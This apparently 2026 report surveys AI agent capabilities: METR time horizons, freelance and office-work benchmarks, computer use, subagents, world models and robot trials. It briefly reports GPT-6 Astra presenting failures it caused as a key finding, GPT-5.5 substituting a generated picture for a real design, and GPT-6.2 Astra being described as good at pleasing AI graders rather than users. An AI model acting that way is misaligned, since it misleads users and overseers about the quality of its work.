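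So Ord's idea may still be right about what happens within a task. Alternatively, agents may make many of their fatal mistakes near the start, for example by misreading the instructions, in which case extra length reduces success less than a constant failure rate implies. This would fit Artificial Analysis' finding that most failures on its analyst questions began with an early wrong turn. Errors in the human timings would have a similar effect. If METR lists a five-hour task as a 20-minute one, an agent's failure on it lowers the agent's measured success rate on short tasks.

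The difference matters to anyone who plans to rerun an agent after it fails. If every attempt at a two-hour task had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of six attempts would succeed 98% of the time. With results like GPT-5's, about a third of the tasks would still be unsolved after six attempts.

### Is 50% too low a bar?

When the Mythos Preview result came out, some commentators concluded that the model had broken METR's graph. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that this was true only at a 50% success rate, which he considers a low bar. He argues that a graph based on that threshold doesn't address reliability, which he sees as the main problem with generative AI.

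Naam is right, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that METR's tasks are still hard enough to measure models when a higher success rate is required. He puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours, well within the range that METR can measure. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and that it expects the same at higher success rates. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because this would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

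Estimates of the 99% horizon depend heavily on the statistical model used. For Opus 4.6, assuming a constant failure rate gives about 10 minutes, while extending a logistic curve through its 50% and 80% horizons gives about 20 seconds. Both figures are extrapolations, and the true value could lie outside the range between them, but they show that a 12-hour horizon at 50% reliability is a poor guide to performance on work that has to be right almost every time.

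Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on how long it takes to check the agent's work. Suppose a job takes a person 12 hours, the agent succeeds half the time, and a person needs an hour to tell whether it has. Trying the agent first then takes one hour of checking plus, in half the cases, 12 hours of work. That averages seven hours, which saves five. If checking takes as long as doing the job, the average is 18 hours, six more than doing the job without the agent.

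Marcus also objects that the graph covers only software tasks, and METR agrees. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Marcus adds that much of the recent progress probably comes from tools such as code interpreters rather than from larger models. That matters more for predicting progress than for judging what an agent can finish, since the tools are part of the agent.

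### Who timed the tasks, and how realistic are they?

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further, arguing that we can learn almost nothing from the graph. Part of his case concerns the people METR timed on the tasks. For the 97 tasks that made up most of the original set, METR had 286 successful timings, or about three per task. It found the participants mainly through its employees' professional contacts. It paid them by the hour, which Witkin thinks gave them a reason to work slowly.

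Hourly pay gave people less reason to work slowly than it might seem, because there were also bonuses for success and speed. On a task that took four hours on average, someone who earned $80 an hour would get another $80 by dawdling for an hour, but $320 for being the fastest. Those who had no hope of being fastest could still gain by going slowly.

The small number of timings is a weakness, but it affects the horizons much more than their growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data under different assumptions about human times, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if all the timings were wrong by as much as individuals typically differ, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. If everyone had taken twice as long as they should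 have, every horizon would be twice too long, but the doubling time would be the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if the bias changed with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule this out, since METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people.

Witkin's other main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. METR itself had listed how they differ from real work: a program marks the results, no other people or agents are involved, a single mistake rarely causes failure, and little changes unless the agent changes it. METR also scored its original tasks for messiness, and no model of the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. He adds that about a third of the task groups he could identify had public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

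METR concedes most of this. It compares its participants to new hires or freelancers, who start out knowing nothing about the project. An employee who knows the code would often finish much sooner, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what that employee does in a day. METR also found that agents scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when it was graded by automatic tests.

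Data from inside the AI companies now indicate the size of the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These are large gains in seven months, but the October rates put the 50% horizon at no more than a few hours, when the best models had long passed 12 hours on METR's tasks.

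At 80% success the gap is wider. Naam calculates a horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes for Google's. Extrapolating METR's trend would give figures 33 and 41 times as long. Some of the difference comes from whose time is measured, because a specialist may need only a tenth of the time METR's participants would take, but that still leaves a factor of three or four. Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

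## Doing real jobs with little instruction

METR's tasks have clear instructions and, mostly, results that a program can score. Few jobs have either. An employee may get a one-line email from a manager and have to work out what to do, whom to ask and when the result is good enough to send.

Doing real jobs with little instruction requires both autonomy and agency, which the 2023 list combined in one item. A coding agent that must ask permission before each command has plenty of agency but little autonomy, the opposite of a thermostat. It might carry out a forty-step repair, from finding the fault to testing the fix, but a person has to approve every step.

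An agent's owner can give it far more autonomy by switching off approvals. Autonomy thus depends partly on permission, and the useful measure is how good the work is when nobody steps in. Anthropic rates its own research work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that no area had reached AL5 by August 2026. About 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform that month. A monitoring system checked their actions in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000, which came to over 21,000 of the more than a billion decisions made that month.

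### What a job adds to a task

*DAYJOB* (2026) is a test of tax work from Surge AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data. In one example, Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to close its sale in October 2026 or January 2027. Under US tax rules, she can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain if she lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly found that she would meet this requirement on either date, but it didn't mention that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027.

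Anna wanted to avoid a large tax bill, but she asked a narrower question. The deadline matters because a sale depends on other people, such as buyers and lenders, and can slip by months. If it did, the earlier advice would need another look, even if Anna didn't ask for one. Across the test's 50 cases and 1,789 files, instructions are also incomplete and records conflict. A program that only compared the agent's answer with the correct one would have passed it, but it takes a tax adviser's judgment to see what the answer lacked.

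OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than earlier models at some parts of working with little instruction. According to the company, Astra requests missing details that could change the outcome, continues with work that doesn't depend on the reply, and waits before making consequential decisions. Earlier models sometimes treated a new message from the user as a new goal and lost track of the original request. These are OpenAI's claims about its own product, and tests built from paid work are better evidence.

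### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected real jobs, mostly by buying past projects from freelancers on Upwork. They kept 240 projects, including floor plans, animated advertisements, product designs, data analysis and games. Each consists of a brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages were higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some took more than 100 hours.

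An agent gets the brief and the files. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's and rate it as worse (meaning a reasonable client would reject it), equally good, or better. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is rated at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues considered using detailed checklists to judge the work, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below a professional standard, particularly in design.

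A majority of three judges decides whether a project passes. *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the leaderboard from Scale Labs, one of the two organisations behind the index, reports 94.4% agreement among the judges. Chance alone could produce agreement this high, because nearly all the early work failed. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

The best agent of October 2025 completed 2.5% of the projects, or 6 out of 240. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects because the US government had restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. That figure corresponds to 35 successes,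 while the 15.8% for all 240 projects corresponds to 38.

With so few projects, sampling error alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 12% to 21%. The leaderboard has no results yet for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or Fable 5.2, so the best rate today is probably higher.

Better equipment explains part of the rise. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. Fable 5 had up to $150 and 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised its work as a demanding client would. The research group Epoch AI thinks the first evaluations probably understated what the models could do. But Opus 4.8 had much the same setup as Fable 5, with a smaller budget to match its lower price per token, and its rate was about half Fable 5's.

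If every Fable 5 attempt had used the full $150, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the professionals. Many attempts will have cost less than $150, but someone would also have to pick out the acceptable 16%.

Scale Labs classified the early agents' failures, and some failures fit more than one category. The work was of amateur quality in 45.6% of failures and incomplete in 35.7%, with problems such as truncated videos. Technical faults such as corrupt files appeared in 17.6%, and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house's design changing from one view to the next. The successes were mostly in audio work, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

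Newer models fail in ways that take longer to spot. One client wanted a different stone in an engagement ring, and Fable 5's design looked good until the judges examined the prongs, which were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was malformed.

Agents did no worse on projects that had taken the professionals longer, whereas in METR's tests they did worse on longer tasks. An agent may be unable to transcribe music that a professional could transcribe quickly, yet make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. An agent's time horizon on software is therefore a poor guide to which freelance jobs it could do.

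The index is easier than freelancing because it leaves out jobs that involve talking to clients, and its briefs come from the people who had already completed the projects, so they contain enough information to do the work. But a second freelancer would presumably fail some of the comparisons too, so 100% isn't a realistic ceiling.

### Most of the marks, but no usable result

Epoch AI tried to automate some of its own office work by giving six models 11 tasks from its daily work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning studies (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee, and it got one attempt with no human help.

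*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model, but at 65% Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including those two newer ones, met the standard for employees.

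Most of the failures that Hong and colleagues describe are errors of judgment. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to learn from, but it crammed its chart with information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

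A high partial score can go with so little usable work because some criteria are easy to meet and because a single serious fault can spoil the rest. Suppose a piece of work has to meet *n* requirements, and the agent meets each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it meets them all is

$$P = p^n$$

If a job has 20 requirements and a system has a 90% chance of meeting each one, only 12% of its results would be fully acceptable. At 97%, 54% would be. Usable work can therefore become common suddenly, after partial scores have risen slowly for a long time.

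Real faults tend to cluster in the same pieces of work, so the outcome is better than the formula predicts. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard for 122 professional tasks with checkable results, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 77.4% with partial credit and passes 45.9% of the tasks outright. If a pass earns full marks, its failed attempts earned 58% on average.

The contrast is starker on AA-Briefcase, a test from Artificial Analysis that scatters the source material across thousands of Slack messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 led at launch but met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met even half the criteria. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but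 missed details that emerge only from combining several sources. Anyone checking for such omissions may have to reread the sources, which is a large part of the job.

By September, Fable 5.1 was rated 1662 on AA-Briefcase and GPT-6 Astra was rated 1562, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. These ratings compare models with each other, so they don't show how many tasks either model now completes in full.

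Epoch's 65% also makes the models look slightly worse than they are, because the group had dropped a basic chart-making task and kept the ones models still fail. It dropped the chart task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### Using a computer

Many jobs depend on programs with menus and buttons designed for people. To use one, an agent receives a screenshot, outputs a click or some typing, and gets a new screenshot that shows the effect. OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on computer tasks done this way. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulated timings, compared with 65.7% at 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

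These scores include partial credit and cover only the tasks that work without internet access, so Astra didn't necessarily finish 72.6% of the tasks. Journal du Net lists Fable 5.1 at 72.9%. That figure probably comes from Anthropic's own report, and OpenAI notes that Anthropic used modified tasks and grading, so the difference means little.

Finding the right button is becoming easier for AI agents. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate items on a screen, Astra scored 92.7% and Sol 76.9%. Working competently in professional software is harder. An agent may find every menu in a 3D design program but fail to detect that the ring it designed looks poorly made. The Center for AI Safety considers competence in professional software one of the weakest skills of the agents it tested.

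### Choosing sub-goals and dividing the work

An agent given a vague goal has to choose its own intermediate goals. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Fable 5.2 to create the most impressive thing he could share with his readers at its launch. His only requirement for the subject or format was that he could embed the result in a post. In one attempt, the model made a video with a twist ending, and Mollick thought the video was about as good as a human expert's. A client with something particular in mind would be harder to please than Mollick, who would have been happy with many different things.

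Yiyou Sun, a researcher on Agents' Last Exam, told The College Fix that AI still struggles to choose how to do a task and to change methods after a failure.

An agent can also pass sub-goals to copies of itself, called subagents. The lead agent writes instructions for each subagent, which works in its own context window and returns a result. Subagents can work in parallel, and none has to hold the whole project in its window. But a subagent has only its instructions and whatever files it can read, so the lead agent must anticipate what each one will need, just as an agent must anticipate what it will need later when it compacts its own context.

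The largest example so far comes from Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that an engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. Over eight days, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents that wrote, tested and reviewed code. The system boots on a laptop and has its own core, drivers, windows, a login screen and an installer. If 1,000 subagents ran throughout, their combined running time was about 22 years.

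An operating system suits a team of agents unusually well. Programmers can specify in advance how its parts connect, and the agents can test whether each part works. An advertising campaign is harder to divide, because each part may be good on its own but not fit with the others. One successful experiment doesn't show how often such projects succeed.

### Is the gap between checkable and open-ended work growing?

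In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They also expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, so performance on open-ended tasks could improve even as the gap grows.

One reason to expect such a gap is that reinforcement learning is easiest on tasks a program can grade. The obvious alternative is to have a model grade the work. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety built an agent that opens the AI's work and the human's, then decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The center adjusted the agent's threshold to match human verdicts on four earlier systems, then tested it on two newer models. The agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's,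 compared with 8.3%.

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them. Using its scores as rewards would be risky, because a model could earn credit for work like GPT-5.5's bathroom picture. Something similar may already be happening. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems and very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but poor at working out what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, although he reports that most user feedback was also negative.

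AutomationBench tests office workflows in sales, finance and other departments. A program marks each attempt by comparing the final state of the records with fixed criteria, according to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. The table compares AutomationBench results with those of two other tests. The first figure for Agents' Last Exam comes from PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* and may refer to an earlier version of the test.

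| Test | Marking | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Program | 17.4% (Claude Fable 5) | 51.4% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Agents' Last Exam, tasks passed | Checkable results | about 25% (at launch) | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Remote Labor Index | People | 2.5% (best agent, October 2025) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

These figures aren't enough to tell whether the gap between AutomationBench and the Remote Labor Index is growing. AutomationBench rose more in percentage points, by 34 compared with 13 for the Remote Labor Index. But the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) rose about fivefold on AutomationBench and sevenfold on the Remote Labor Index. The two gains were also measured over different periods.

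Fable 5 appears in both rows, and it did about as badly on the office workflows as on the freelance projects. The workflows were hard even though they were checkable, but being checkable may have made them easier to improve on, since Fable 5.2 tripled the score within months. If Fable 5.2 were tested on the Remote Labor Index, a rate of around 20% would support Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, and one of around 45% would count heavily against them.

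The evidence that models are worse at open-ended work than at well-defined work is stronger than the evidence that this gap is growing. In Epoch's test, the leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. But METR rated newer models as borderline on an open-ended research task where models a year earlier had clearly fallen short, so models are improving at open-ended work too.

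The boundary between the two kinds of work can also move. Harvey LAB-AA makes legal work easier to check by giving the model a detailed brief and a list of requirements. Work with any material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that, by OpenAI's account, GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2. But somebody has to write the requirements first, and a similar list for Anna's condo would have caught the missing deadline only if its author had thought to include it.

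## Understanding and acting in the physical world

The fifth item on the 2023 list, a better understanding of the physical world, combines three abilities that a system can have separately, just as many people can explain how to juggle but can't do it. The first is answering questions about objects and space, such as whether a cello case would fit in an overhead rack. The second is predicting what will happen next, such as whether the case will slide when the train brakes. The third is acting through a body, such as lifting the case without hitting another passenger.

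In 2023, the UK government said frontier models had some ability to reason about objects, such as how to stack different items so they don't fall. It suggested that further improvement might require training on video. For robots, it cited Google DeepMind's RT-2, which accepted commands in ordinary language. High computing costs, slow responses and unexpected changes in the surroundings were still problems.

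### Answering questions about objects and space

A language model processes an image as tokens. A vision encoder cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and converts each into a list of numbers like those that represent words. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. Attention then works across both words and patches, so when the model processes the word "rack" in a question, it can use information from the patches that show the rack.

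Video takes up many more tokens than a still image. At 196 tokens per frame and 30 frames a second, one minute would take up about 350,000 tokens, a third of a large context window. Developers therefore sample a few frames or compress the video. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a robot model whose encoder turns its recent camera history into a fixed number of tokens, however many frames there are. Either method can lose a brief movement. Patches also contain no direct measurement of depth, so the model has to infer whether a small patch of brown is a nearby cello or a distant wardrobe.

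*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used 288 videos of indoor scenes to test spatial understanding, with more than 5,000 questions such as how far apart two objects are or which way to turn to reach the door. People scored 79%, and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored less than 50%. The models came closest to people in estimating sizes and distances, and were furthest behind on layouts and routes. Prompting them to reason in words, which helps a lot with planning puzzles, didn't raise their scores, but having them draw a map of the room first improved their judgment of distances.

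Gemini 1.5 Pro is now several generations old, and newer models can get around some weaknesses by using tools. For example, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 reads a pressure gauge by zooming in on the dial and writing code to calculate the needle's position on the scale, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 gives robots a sharper brain*.

Its successor, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can find the moment in a video when an action finishes or should stop. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports an accuracy of 91.3% and an average error of 0.96 seconds. The model was less accurate at judging how much of a task was complete. It chose the correct range (0–20%, 20–40% and so on) only 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, according to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*. Partial progress can be harder to see than completion, which often has a visible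 sign, such as a closed drawer. A half-folded shirt, for example, can look much like a crumpled one.

### Predicting pictures or predicting features

A world model predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions. Google DeepMind's Genie models do this by generating images. The first Genie (2024) learned from videos of platform games, with no record of which buttons the players had pressed. One part of the system compared successive frames and assigned each change to one of eight possible actions. Another part predicted the next frame's tokens from the earlier frames and the action. Training adjusted the weights to make the real frame's tokens more probable, as pre-training does with text. After training, a person can choose the actions, and the model generates the resulting frames. Genie 3 (2025) generates a world from a written description at 24 frames a second and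 keeps it consistent for a few minutes.

A model that predicts pictures has to fill in every leaf on a tree, although nobody can predict how each will move and it rarely matters. Meta's V-JEPA line avoids this by predicting abstract features, which are lists of numbers that summarise what is in each part of a video. The training software hides part of a clip. An encoder *E* converts the visible part *x* into features, and a predictor *P* uses them to estimate the features of the hidden part. A second encoder, *Ē*, processes the whole clip *y* and supplies the correct answer for the hidden part:

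$$\text{loss} = \lVert P(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y)_{\text{hidden}} \rVert_1$$

The bars mean the software adds up the differences between the two lists, ignoring their signs. Training then changes *E* and *P* to make the total smaller. An encoder could get a perfect score by producing the same numbers for every video, which would be useless. To discourage this, *Ē* is a slowly updated copy of *E* that training doesn't adjust directly.

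A robot can use such a model to compare actions before it moves. For *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues trained a model on over a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, which taught it how the arm's movements change the scene. The user supplies a photograph of the desired result, and the robot does the following:

1. It converts the current camera image and the photograph into features.
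2. It generates many possible sequences of movements and predicts the features that each would lead to.
3. It keeps the sequences whose predicted features are closest to those of the photograph, generates similar ones, and repeats the comparison.
4. It makes the first movement of the best sequence, takes a new image and starts again.

The system searches for a plan as a classical planner does in Blocksworld, except that it has learned the rules from video. In two laboratories where the researchers had collected no training data, robot arms picked up unfamiliar cups and boxes and put them in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts. Planning each movement took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes using Cosmos, a world model from Nvidia that generates video.

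### Does realistic video mean correct physics?

A video can look realistic but get the physics wrong, much as GPT-5.5's picture of a bathroom was attractive although the 3D model was malformed. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tested video models on 66 real events, such as falling dominoes, each filmed twice from three angles. The models had to continue each video from its beginning, and a program compared where and when things moved with what had really happened. A score of 100% means that the model's video matches the real one as well as the two real takes match each other.

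The best model scored about 30%. OpenAI's Sora scored only about 10%, although its videos were the hardest to tell from real ones. The best model started from a short clip, which shows how fast objects are moving, while Sora had to start from a single frame. This difference can't fully explain Sora's low score, because other models that started from a single frame also beat it.

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) suggests why. The researchers trained models on simulated videos of objects moving and colliding under known physical laws. With more data and larger models, the predictions became nearly perfect for speeds and sizes like those in training. The predictions failed outside that range, however large the models were. The models seemed to copy the most similar training example, with colour counting more than size, speed or shape. If all the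 blue objects in training had been squares, a blue ball could turn into a square as it moved. These models were small by commercial standards, and training on a much wider range of videos may leave fewer such gaps.

Psychologists test infants' grasp of physics by showing them impossible events, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen, and measuring whether they look longer. Researchers can test a world model in a similar way by checking whether its prediction error jumps. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) found that V-JEPA picked out the impossible video 98% of the time on a test called IntPhys, while models that predict pixels did little better than chance. Later that year, Meta released IntPhys 2, which uses more complex scenes. But on this test, most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, while people were nearly perfect.

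### From camera images to motor commands

Most robots still follow a fixed program or a remote operator. The newer general-purpose robots described here use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. *RT-2* (2023) established this method. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) compares RT-2 to GPT-3, the model that convinced many researchers of what language models could do. To build RT-2, Google took a model that could already describe images and trained it further on web data and robot recordings together. RT-2 represented the robot's actions as text tokens, so it could output a movement the same way it output a sentence. It could also use what it had learned from the web to handle objects and instructions that weren't in the robot recordings.

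Generating movements token by token is slow, and a robot arm needs a steady stream of commands. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April 2026, therefore has two parts. A vision-language model with 4 billion weights processes the images and the instruction. A smaller network with 860 million weights, called the action expert, generates a "chunk" of movements at once. The robot carries out part of the chunk, then gets a new one based on fresh images. Most of the company's arms receive 50 commands a second.

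In training, the aim is to make the demonstrated movements as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t}, C_t)\right]$$

Here *a* is the next *H* steps of movement, *o* is the recent camera images and joint positions, *C* is the instruction with any other context, and *θ* is the weights. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps into a usable movement. This matters when a task can be done well in several ways. If half the demonstrators reached around a cup on the left and half on the right, a model that averaged their movements would hit the cup.

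Demonstrations also vary in quality. Ai and colleagues label each one with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, so the model can learn from failures. When they use the model, they prompt it for a fast attempt with a quality score of 5 and no mistakes.

π0.7 also uses a world model. "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grip the handle, so an image generator draws what the cameras should show once the step is complete, and the robot moves to match the picture. In one test, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although all its training data showed food going the other way. The pictures were critical to success.

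Google splits the work differently, using a reasoning model to observe the room, choose the next step and check progress, and a vision-language-action model to move the robot (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Together, the models can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. A smaller version can adapt to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples.

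Skills can also transfer between robots. Physical Intelligence's model π0.7 folded T-shirts with a large industrial robot for which the company had collected no folding data. It succeeded 80% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Its performance matched that of ten very experienced operators who controlled the same robot remotely and were trying the task on it for the first time, but this doesn't show that it folds as well as a person does by hand.

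π0.7 is less reliable on new tasks. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that it succeeded in only 5% of its attempts to use an air fryer without guidance, but in 95% when a person guided it. A single command wasn't enough to get it to make toast either. The company behind π0.7 presents the air fryer as evidence that the model can combine old skills in new ways. The Decoder points out that the training data included a different robot opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to π0.7's task of putting in a sweet potato. Ai and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell how new any task is with a dataset this large.

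### How well robots work outside the laboratory

Even in a laboratory, success varies greatly from task to task. Innovation Post lists these results for Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026. All but one are for a humanoid robot with five-fingered hands.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Precise insertion (two-fingered gripper) | 89.6% |
| Picking objects from a shelf | 76.3% |
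| Picking objects from a table | 68.4% |
| Picking objects from the floor | 45.7% |
| Closing a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Closing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | 32% |

Screwing in a bulb is much harder for the robot than unscrewing one, probably because it has to line up the threads and sense whether they have caught. A language model could write instructions for either task equally easily.

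Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November. Google reports success rates 30% to 100% higher than before, depending on the task, and movements 20% to 30% faster. Doubling the rate for ziplock bags, for example, would bring it to 80%. The company also tested the model on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, where a humanoid robot took metal brackets from bins and arranged them in trays in the order each car needed. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports a 96% success rate but not the number of trials.

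If the 96% success rate is per bracket, a tray of ten would be entirely correct only 66% of the time. Kanishka Rao of Google DeepMind expects the remaining 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Developers also have to choose between high accuracy at a few tasks and competence at many. The model runs on remote servers, so commands arrive with a delay, which is one of the problems on the 2023 list.

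The best test in unfamiliar surroundings took place in September 2026, when Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, tried its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes. The robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold towels or make a bed. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) describes unusually strict rules. Figure fixed the model and the scoring in advance, gave no credit for partly finished tasks, and counted any human intervention for safety as a failure. The robot had at most three minutes to fold a towel, and the corners had to meet within an inch.

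The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 52% to 61%. If the three chores were equally hard and independent, the robot would complete all three in about 18% of homes. It can also be slow. In the videos described by 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), it tidied a room in about a minute and a half but took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

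Figure calls these results "zero-shot", which can be misleading. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* makes clear that the homes and objects were new, but the robot had practised all three chores elsewhere. The results show that a robot can do familiar chores in a new home, but not how it would handle a chore it had never practised.

Commercial robots often rely on people for difficult cases. A clothes-folding robot with an earlier Physical Intelligence model ran without help 92% of the time at a laundry, and another packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse with little intervention (RoboHorizon, *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials*, 2026). If the 92% refers to working time, the laundry robot needs about 38 minutes of help in an eight-hour shift. One remote worker could then look after several robots, provided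 they didn't all need help at once. Owners of NEO, a home robot that 1X is taking orders for at $20,000, can similarly schedule a remote expert to supervise tasks it can't yet do alone, though this lets the expert see inside their home.

The longest of these trials, which lasted ten months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, involved a narrow task. Figure's previous robot placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. BMW had to add barriers and improve the factory's wireless network.

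### Why robot data are scarce, and where more comes from

The internet contains trillions of words that people wrote for their own reasons, but hardly any records of motor commands. The largest public robot dataset, Open X-Embodiment, has about a million episodes from 22 kinds of robot, according to the website Live in the Future. People had to set up the robots and guide them through the tasks in real time. By the site's own estimate, each episode costs $5 to $50, so a dataset of that size would cost $5 million to $50 million.

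Operating a robot remotely gives the best data, because the recording contains both the camera footage and the exact commands that worked. Demonstrations can be collected more cheaply without a robot. *RDT2* collected over 10,000 hours of them by having people do household tasks with a portable hand-held device.

Ordinary video of people is cheaper still. Figure plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores, according to *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026). Its dataset, Index, grows by about 50,000 hours of video a day. It wasn't obvious that such video would help robots, because it doesn't record how hard a hand squeezes and human hands differ from robot hands. Figure tested this by training two otherwise identical models on the same recordings of the three chores. The model that had first trained on Index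 succeeded in 56% of trials in the unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for the model that hadn't.

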